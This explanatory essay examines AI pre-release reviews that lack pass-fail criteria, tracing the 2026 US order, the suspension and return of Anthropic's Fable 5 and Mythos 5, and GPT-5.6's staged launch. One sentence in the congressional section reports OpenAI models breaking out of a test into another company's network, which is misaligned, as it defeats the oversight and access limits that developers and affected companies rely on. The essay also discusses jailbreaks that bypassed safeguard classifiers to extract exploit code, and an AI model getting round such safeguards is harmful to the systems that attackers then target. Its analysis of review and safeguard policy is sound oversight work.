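# Review regimes that begin before their pass-fail criteria are defined

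## What does it mean for a review to lack pass-fail criteria?

A pre-release review examines a product before its maker puts it on the market. Governments have long reviewed new drugs, medical devices and aircraft designs this way, and they review exports of sensitive technology before the goods leave the country. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to review advanced AI models, mostly out of concern that a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon. Pass-fail criteria define which results count as a pass and which as a fail. Aircraft certifiers have these criteria in writing, but reviewers of AI models often proceed without written criteria. Earlier decisions, gradual habit or pressure from the companies under review may then determine the outcome instead.

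### The parts of a review

A review has five parts: a trigger, a measurement, a passing result, someone who decides, and a consequence for failing. Great Britain's roadworthiness test for cars has all five. The first test is due when a car turns three. The tester measures brakes, emissions and tyres, among much else. To pass, a car must have tyre tread at least 1.6 millimetres deep. A tester at a licensed garage decides whether the car passes, using limits that the government wrote. A car that fails gets no certificate, and without a valid certificate the owner may not drive it on the road except to a repair or another test.

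A review without pass-fail criteria is like a tyre inspection without the 1.6-millimetre minimum tread depth. The tester can still measure 2.1 millimetres of tread and must still issue or withhold a certificate, but has no threshold for deciding which.

International risk-management standards are meant to prevent this by putting the criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which surveys where AI practice departs from those standards, treats setting criteria as a step before any assessment. Evaluators then compare the results with the criteria. Some industries have very exact criteria. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable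 and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In the wide band between those limits, safety engineers commonly ask operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves room for judgment.

### Which products enter review, and which pass

The word "threshold" can mean a coverage threshold, which determines which products are reviewed, or an acceptance threshold, which determines which of them pass. In the car test, the coverage threshold is the car's third birthday and the acceptance threshold is 1.6 millimetres of tread. These are hard to confuse because they measure different things, but for AI models officials can set both thresholds on the same scale. One score on a hacking test could determine whether a model needs a review, and another score on the same test could determine whether its developer should release it.

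Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, shows the difference between a trigger for review and a pass-fail criterion. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends using it as an initial filter to find models that deserve scrutiny, but warns against using it alone to choose safety measures. According to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the filter can miss small models with harmful abilities and swamp evaluators with large harmless ones. A model does not fail a review simply because it is large. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that whether a developer may deploy a large model should depend on whether the model poses a risk, which only an evaluation can establish.

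Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets a threshold for which models it covers but none for which models pass. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified measure of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The order names no result that would stop a release, and one clause rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, nonetheless described the framework that officials built under the order as a way of evaluating which models "can be released". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a structure through which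 developers and officials find out whether a model counts as covered. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot rule out that it also defines a failing result.

### Four ways for the acceptance threshold to be missing

Sometimes a review has no pass-fail criteria at all. Reviewers measure and report, but nobody has decided which finding would stop a release or what the developer would then have to do. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O’Brien collected comments from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, asked that the final framework include clear expectations for how companies will act on evaluation findings before passing a model on. His request implies that these expectations had not yet been set.

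In other reviews, the threshold is only a word, such as "safe" or "adequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one company a score of 10% on whether it had defined, at least qualitatively, how much risk it would tolerate. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level and had written of "severe harm" without defining it. The graders called this vague and discretionary. Such wording helps critics a little, since they can hold the company to it, but two people who disagree about a release can both claim that it supports them.

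A threshold may also exist but be secret. There are decent reasons for secrecy. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them, and a precise account of what counts as dangerous hacking ability is useful to hostile governments. But outsiders cannot tell a secret threshold from a non-existent one. In October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 60 pages of records it had found on the US framework, including a seven-page text of the framework itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter, notes that the letter does not indicate what the framework requires.

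Secrecy can also hide vague criteria. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Companies at the meeting could read the document but not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both reports rest on unnamed sources and concern which models are covered, not which ones pass, but vague and secret pass-fail criteria would create the same practical difficulty. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a developer has limited means of challenging a designation when the record is classified and no standard is defined.

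Finally, the reviewed party may set the threshold. Many AI companies publish capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. These can be public and fairly precise, but they are not set independently. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise companies to set limits on risk for now, but hold that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to do so.

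Independence can also be limited within government. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the coverage threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. This is less serious than letting a company assess itself, because the director isn't selling a model.

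### Rules and standards

An older legal distinction, between rules and standards, covers part of what it means to lack pass-fail criteria. A rule fixes the test in advance, as in "the model may answer no more than 5% of dangerous requests". A standard, such as "the safeguards must be reasonably effective", leaves the content to whoever judges each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards. The paper treats the law's level of detail as a separate matter, so a rule can be one crude number or forty pages of tables.

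The timing shifts work between writing the criteria and applying them. Rules usually take a lot of work to write. Standards take little work to write but a lot to use, both for the people who must guess what they require and for the judge who must work it out. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. But a rule also prohibits some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct, because its author could not foresee every case.

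On this reasoning, a standard is a defensible choice for AI models. Few frontier models come out in a year, so the effort of writing a rule would serve few cases, and a rule about this year's hacking test may be useless by next year. A review that uses a standard therefore doesn't necessarily lack criteria. But standards in ordinary law depend on past decisions. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to so many accidents that a competent lawyer can predict a good deal about the next one. The first official to ask whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" has no such decisions to consult, and at that point the standard gives hardly more guidance than no standard at all.

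### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an agency tests a new model that completes 6 of 10 hacking tasks. Its safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, block 97% of dangerous requests. The agency's only instruction is to approve models that are "adequately safe". Two competent reviewers could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether to approve the model.

The reviewers may be comparing the new model with different things. Suppose the best model already on sale completes 5 of the 10 tasks and blocks 95% of dangerous requests. The new model is slightly more capable and better guarded than that one, and if the agency kept a criminal from using it, he could still use the old one. The refusing reviewer compares the new model with what an ordinary criminal can manage without AI, say 1 task in 10, and sees a large jump. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers also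 differ, measuring added risk against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The researchers warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the comparison point keeps moving and total risk climbs unnoticed.

The reviewers may also disagree about whether the agency must show that the model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. If the ten tasks are a random sample of all tasks of their kind, a score of 6 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true success rate. With a range that wide, the agency couldn't show danger, because the model might be weaker than the one already on sale, and the developer couldn't show safety, because the true rate might be as high as 88%.

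The two reviewers also tolerate different amounts of error. The approving reviewer has in mind someone who tries once, and accepts a leak of up to 5%, so a safeguard that blocks 97% of requests is good enough. The refusing reviewer has in mind someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches one half at 23 attempts and 95% at 100. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 attempts, the safeguard would have to block about 99.9% of requests. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and companies close suspicious accounts, so these figures are only a guide.

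More testing would narrow the range for the success rate, to roughly 50% to 70% with 60 successes in 100 tasks. But it would not determine the comparison point, the burden of proof or the tolerable leak, which someone has to choose.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Adequately safe" doesn't meet that standard. An agency could meet it by refusing a model unless its developer shows, with 95% confidence, that the safeguards block at least 95% of the requests in a set test. This rule needs no comparison model, puts the burden of proof on the developer, and allows safeguards to miss up to 5% of requests. A model whose safeguards block 97% of 1,000 test requests would pass, but the same result on only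 100 requests would fail because the true rate could be as low as about 92%. The rule might be bad, and 95% might be far too lenient, but different reviewers would reach the same verdict under it and an outsider could check their work.

### False approval and false refusal

A reviewer can approve a product that should have been stopped (a false approval) or stop one that should have gone through (a false refusal). False refusals harm the people who would have used the product. For example, a model that is good at breaking into systems is also good at finding flaws for defenders to repair. Given the same evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Reducing both requires better evidence. False approvals are also easier to notice, since they may lead to incidents that investigators can trace, while few people notice the lack of a product they never had.

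Whoever gives a verdict has weighed false approvals against false refusals, knowingly or not. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the model is dangerous, *A* the loss from a false approval and *R* the loss from a false refusal. Approving has an expected loss of *pA* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, so approval is the better choice when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). That threshold is 10% if a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So a reviewer who approves a model they think has a 10% chance of being dangerous is acting as though a false approval were at most nine times as bad. The reviewer may never have considered this ratio and might reject it on seeing it written down.

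*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same point about the company with the undefined "acceptable" level. It grants that the science of AI risk assessment is immature, but still says the company should state its current tolerance for risk, since the company "nonetheless will operate with one". The point also applies to reviews that end without a verdict. If the developer can release the model after the 30 days whatever the reviewers found, then every result passes the review, and the only threshold left is the developer's own.

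## What happened when the United States began reviewing AI models in 2026?

The US government began restricting AI models before it had finished designing its review. Executive Order 14409, dated June 2, gave officials 60 days to choose a coverage threshold and design a procedure with developers. Before the 60 days were up, the government had forced two Anthropic models off the market and then let them return, and OpenAI had kept a third model from the public for about two weeks at the White House's request. Officials decided each case separately and have published very little about what would have changed their decisions.

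The government was already testing AI models before June 2026. In May, the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. From June, the government's concerns could delay or undo a release.

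### What the June order asked for

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified coverage threshold, rules out a licensing requirement, and requires officials to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

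The government's 30 days of access come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which might be banks or power companies that want to repair their software. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The order sets no timetable for public release. It also does not define who qualifies as a partner, beyond stating the purpose of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore decide who gets a model first without ever deciding whether it is safe enough for public release.

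The licensing clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer who felt coerced could not sue under the order alone. The analysis on Mondaq predicted that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk its reputation and invite national-security scrutiny. Developers saw an example of such scrutiny ten days after the order was signed.

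### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

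Fable 5 had already been through a form of review before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the model's safeguards by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. According to the version of a Reuters story carried by the security news site teiss, a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release. That source is unnamed and has an interest in the matter. If the account is right, one part of the government failed a model that another part had passed days earlier.

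At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a government licence before making either model available to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit later filed in a lawsuit over the review. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

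Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which also carried the Reuters story. The concern was plausible. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters, and Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

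Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog pointed out that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

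Anthropic understood the reason differently. It said the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary Fable 5 account could use a good enough bypass to reach some of the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for Mythos partners. But a reviewer would need different evidence for each: who is trying to get access and how for the espionage risk, and how much the bypass unlocks for the safeguard problem. Officials may have had intelligence about the espionage risk that they could not put in a letter, in which case neither Anthropic nor the public could assess it.

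Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. With the bypass, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same work to weaker models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

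These results are strong evidence that the particular output in the report gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the safeguards. A reviewer worried about a patient foreign intelligence service might care less about what the first bypass produced than about researchers finding one within three days of launch. Anthropic says it had expected minor bypasses. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it believes the Amazon technique got through only requests within that margin, not dangerous ones.

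In its June 12 statement, Anthropic objected that a standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is probably true, since no company claims to have safeguards that nobody can bypass. But Anthropic had to infer the standard from a single decision. The government hadn't stated one, and Lutnick's letter gave a different reason for the decision.

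### What ended the restrictions

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that a licence was no longer needed to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. His department had evaluated "diversion risks", and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter permitted access only for "certain trusted partners", as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* (2026). Neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Fable 5 stayed under control.

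The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials were asking who would hold the model, because a vetted bank is less likely than an anonymous subscriber to pass it to a foreign army. Anyone could use Fable 5, so officials had to rely on its safeguards.

On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic, which gave the most detailed public explanation, said it had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the other cases, it said, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. To reduce the chance of a dangerous answer, the company accepted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase.

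The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not show how well the filter would handle a new one. Even with that technique, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. How much that matters depends on whether Anthropic is right that the remaining answers reveal little. The company did not mention any blocking rate that officials had required, so a developer in the same position could not tell whether 95% would have been enough.

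Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, its opinion can't explain why Fable 5 was unacceptable on June 12 and acceptable on June 30. The reason may instead have been the repair of the one known bypass, Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation, or intelligence that outsiders have not seen. CAISI's own account might have helped explain the change, but officials had told it to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

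Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also offered staff, computing power and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work. Anthropic has not described the promises as a condition of getting its models back.

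### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two describe how soon it could cause real-world harm.

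| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
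| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain because a small model could reproduce the results. Anthropic described the technique as narrow, which implies a low score for breadth as well. A shared scale would at least have let Anthropic and the Commerce Department identify where they disagreed, such as whether the breadth score was too low, instead of arguing about whether the finding was "concerning".

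The draft does not yet set a pass-fail criterion. Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores, or which combination should lead a developer to withdraw a model or a government to order its withdrawal. Its one firm commitment is to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. That does not settle any of the harder cases, including the one that prompted the scale.

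The capability-gain score also has the "boiling frog" problem, because a jailbreak that exposes the same hacking ability will score lower as the models already on the market improve. The companies that wrote the scale would also have their own products rated on it. Anthropic called the proposal a work in progress and said it wanted the eventual rules to be "codified in strong regulation" and to apply equally to all frontier developers.

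### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5.

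A source told Axios that the US government stepped in because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for such models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration also believed a staggered release would give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Officials would approve customers case by case, on criteria that TechSpot described as unclear.

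None of these reasons involved a known failure of GPT-5.6's safeguards. Officials were worried about Mythos and used "Mythos-like" as a makeshift coverage threshold, more than a month before the official one was due. This was a reasonable trigger for closer testing, since a second model with similar abilities could do similar harm, but OpenAI could not tell from it what the tests had to show.

OpenAI described the limits as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) contrasted this voluntary arrangement with the directive that Anthropic had disputed and had to obey. The two differ in law but perhaps less in practice, and Semafor described the reviews under the new order as "nominally voluntary". According to Axios' source,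 OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before the Anthropic directive, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. Still, by late June the company knew what the Commerce Department could do to a model that was already on sale.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the model went on general release on July 9. The reports don't include a score the model had to reach or a change OpenAI had to make. Fable 5 came back after a specific repair, but outsiders know only that officials ran more tests on GPT-5.6 and stopped asking for limits.

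A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". This matches the legal terms of the June order but is harder to reconcile with Axios' earlier report that Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. If the official is right, the review had no acceptance threshold, and OpenAI could have released the model on June 26 whatever the tests showed. The unnamed sources' account implies that there was some kind of threshold, known only to the people applying it. OpenAI could have tested which account was true by releasing the model against the government's wishes, but it did not.

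### The framework that officials would not publish

On August 3 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. By the end of June, Anthropic had also been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. The companies whose models the review was most likely to cover therefore helped design it. Consulting them made sense because developers know their models best, but independent researchers and smaller companies did not get the same chance.

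The next day officials briefed a larger group on the document. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Uninvited companies had no way of learning what was in it, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). Asked about the secrecy, the official had said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

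A few details of the framework leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt open models, which anyone can download and run. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the administration was considering including them after all. With an exemption, the coverage threshold would apply only to closed models. An open model and a closed one could get the same score on the classified hacking test, and only the closed one would be reviewed, even though a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

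Critics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" to regulate such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. In September a coalition of groups warned in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework known only to the largest companies could help entrench them and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to steer the body that oversees it. The signatories had not seen the framework, so they could describe how this might happen but couldn't show that the framework favoured anyone.

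Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework's text through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It wrote to four agencies on August 7 (one of the letters is *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026) and sued them on September 1. According to the complaint, the group wanted the text, the terms on which companies take part, and the criteria for giving or withholding access to models, but not the classified benchmarks or the coverage threshold. The group also argued that speed mattered because companies release new models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply its hidden rules to several of them before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

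The government seemed to cooperate at first. By mid-September it had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, although Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides also reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Despite that agreement, the White House refused on October 30 to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

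Protect Democracy posted the refusal letter and its index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises both. The framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions. One covers classified national-security material, another rests on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, and the third protects presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

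The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. Perhaps only part of it is classified, such as a passage that reveals the coverage threshold, but the government said it could not separate out any part for release. If the text was already classified on August 4, the company staff who read it that day should have had security clearances. The exemption for internal deliberations also seems not to suit a finished document that officials had shown to outsiders. A judge would have to decide these questions, and as of November 6 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them.

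The index lists 28 messages, totalling 46 pages, that identify for AI companies the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Twenty-seven are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. They are dated from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework and continued for at least six weeks after it was finished. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, which suggests that developers proposed the names and officials approved them. The index does not show how often officials refused.

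Little else is public about later reviews. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. This seems to have caused no public dispute, perhaps because the model raised no concerns or because both sides had learned to settle them privately.

The only record the index lists in response to the request for the framework's legal basis is a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security, which Trump signed in final form nine days later. The government withheld that draft too. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) maintains that the review has no legal authority. If the framework is as voluntary as the White House says, it may need little, since the government can ask companies for access without a special law. The government would need more authority to stop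 a release, and it relied on export law the only time it openly did so.

### Questions from Congress and new deadlines in December

On the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask how the administration decided which models to restrict. The senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In the sixth question, they asked for the criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting restrictions" and how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can fix, and a capability that is unacceptable in itself. If Anthropic had had an answer on June 12, it could have known whether to repair a filter or give up on the release.

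The senators also asked which agency decides, whether a company can see and rebut the evidence, and whether it can appeal. Another question was under what authority officials could request changes to a model while an export control was possible. That question concerns bargaining, because a company facing a worldwide ban may accept a change that no published rule requires. Unless someone records the terms, the next company cannot learn from them.

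The senators thought the government had reason to act, and pointed to an incident in July when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's network. But they objected that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, citing a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the June 12 directive. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but the worry is plausible for any business that built a product on Fable 5 and lost access to it on a Friday evening.

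The Secure AI Development Act, a bill from signatory Mark Warner, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to a September summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would make clear that developers must take part, but a mandate alone would not define what counts as a pass.

The administration's AI task force and the leading developers also have a separate, nonbinding accord. On December 3 they set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, the White House said the companies have also committed to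 establishing minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired.

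## How do criteria form when nobody has written them?

The first officials to review a product without written criteria can rely only on their own judgment. Later officials can also look at what the first ones did. The next time the Commerce Department considers withdrawing an AI model, its staff may remember that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic trained a filter to block one bypass in over 99% of cases. They could easily start treating 99% as a requirement, although nobody has announced one.

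An acceptance threshold can form by precedent, when reviewers treat an earlier decision as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. It can also form by drift, through small steps that each seem normal but add up to a change nobody decided on. Or it can form by capture, when the reviewed industry steers the review toward its own interests.

### Precedent

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, judges publish the reasons for their decisions, and later judges normally decide similar cases the same way. A judge who wants a different result can distinguish the precedent by arguing that the new case differs in a way that matters. A higher court can also overrule a precedent and replace it with a new rule.

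Reviewers can build a criterion one decision at a time by distinguishing new cases from earlier ones. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI model whose safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests. A second developer, whose model also blocks 95%, asks for approval on the same basis. That model's reviewer refuses because the earlier model went only to vetted companies, while the new one is for the public. If she puts this reason in writing, the criterion now has two parts, the blocking rate and who can use the model, and a third developer can predict more about its own review than the second could.

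*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models this process mathematically. The judges in the model want the law to suit their own policy preferences, but distinguishing a precedent takes effort. Although each judge's bias distorts the law, the law improves on average as cases accumulate, because the biases cancel out and the new distinctions make it more precise. A companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), finds that when judges replace old rules instead of refining them, the law is unstable and rarely settles on efficient rules.

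These are theoretical results about appellate courts, and AI review may not work the same way. Reviewers' biases cancel only if they differ in direction, and officials in one office under one administration may share the same biases. Reviewers also have few frontier models a year to learn from. Most importantly, a reviewer can distinguish a new case from an earlier one only if she knows the reasons for the earlier decision. Outsiders know roughly what Anthropic changed before Fable 5 came back, but not which change satisfied the officials.

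Precedent is fairly easy to recognise where it works. Reviewers publish their reasons, decide similar cases the same way, and explain any departure. An observer could test whether precedent is working by giving an informed outsider the earlier decisions and a new case file, then asking her to predict the verdict.

### When applicants cite the most lenient approval

A company that wants approval will look for the past approval that was easiest to get, not a typical one. In some systems it needs only one precedent, as when a medical device maker compares its device with one already on the market. A small model shows how this can affect an acceptance threshold.

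Suppose an agency intends a certain bar, but each reviewer's personal bar misses it by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If applicants can always cite the most lenient past approval, the bar in force after *n* decisions is that of the most lenient reviewer so far. Its error is a running maximum, so the bar can loosen but never tighten. If reviewers instead apply the average of the *n* past bars, strict and lenient errors tend to cancel, and the typical error shrinks to *s* divided by the square root of *n*.

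| Past decisions | Most lenient approval governs: average leniency | Average of past bars governs: typical error, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *s* |
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 0.32*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 0.10*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 0.03*s* |

Say the agency intends safeguards to block 95% of dangerous requests, and *s* is one percentage point. The bar in force would be about 93.5% after 10 decisions and about 92.5% after 100, even though the typical reviewer would still have 95% in mind. After 100 decisions, the safeguards could let through 7.5% of dangerous requests instead of the 5% the agency intended.

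The model probably overstates the speed of the slide, because applicants cite approved products rather than the lowest score each reviewer would have accepted. If a reviewer would have accepted 92% but only ever saw products at 97%, nobody learns how lenient she was. However, developers have a reason to build close to the bar, because stricter filters also block more harmless requests. The assumption that reviewers' errors are normally distributed also matters, because it allows for a rare reviewer who is extremely lenient. If errors were spread evenly over a fixed range with the same *s*, the bar could never become more than 1.7*s* too lenient.

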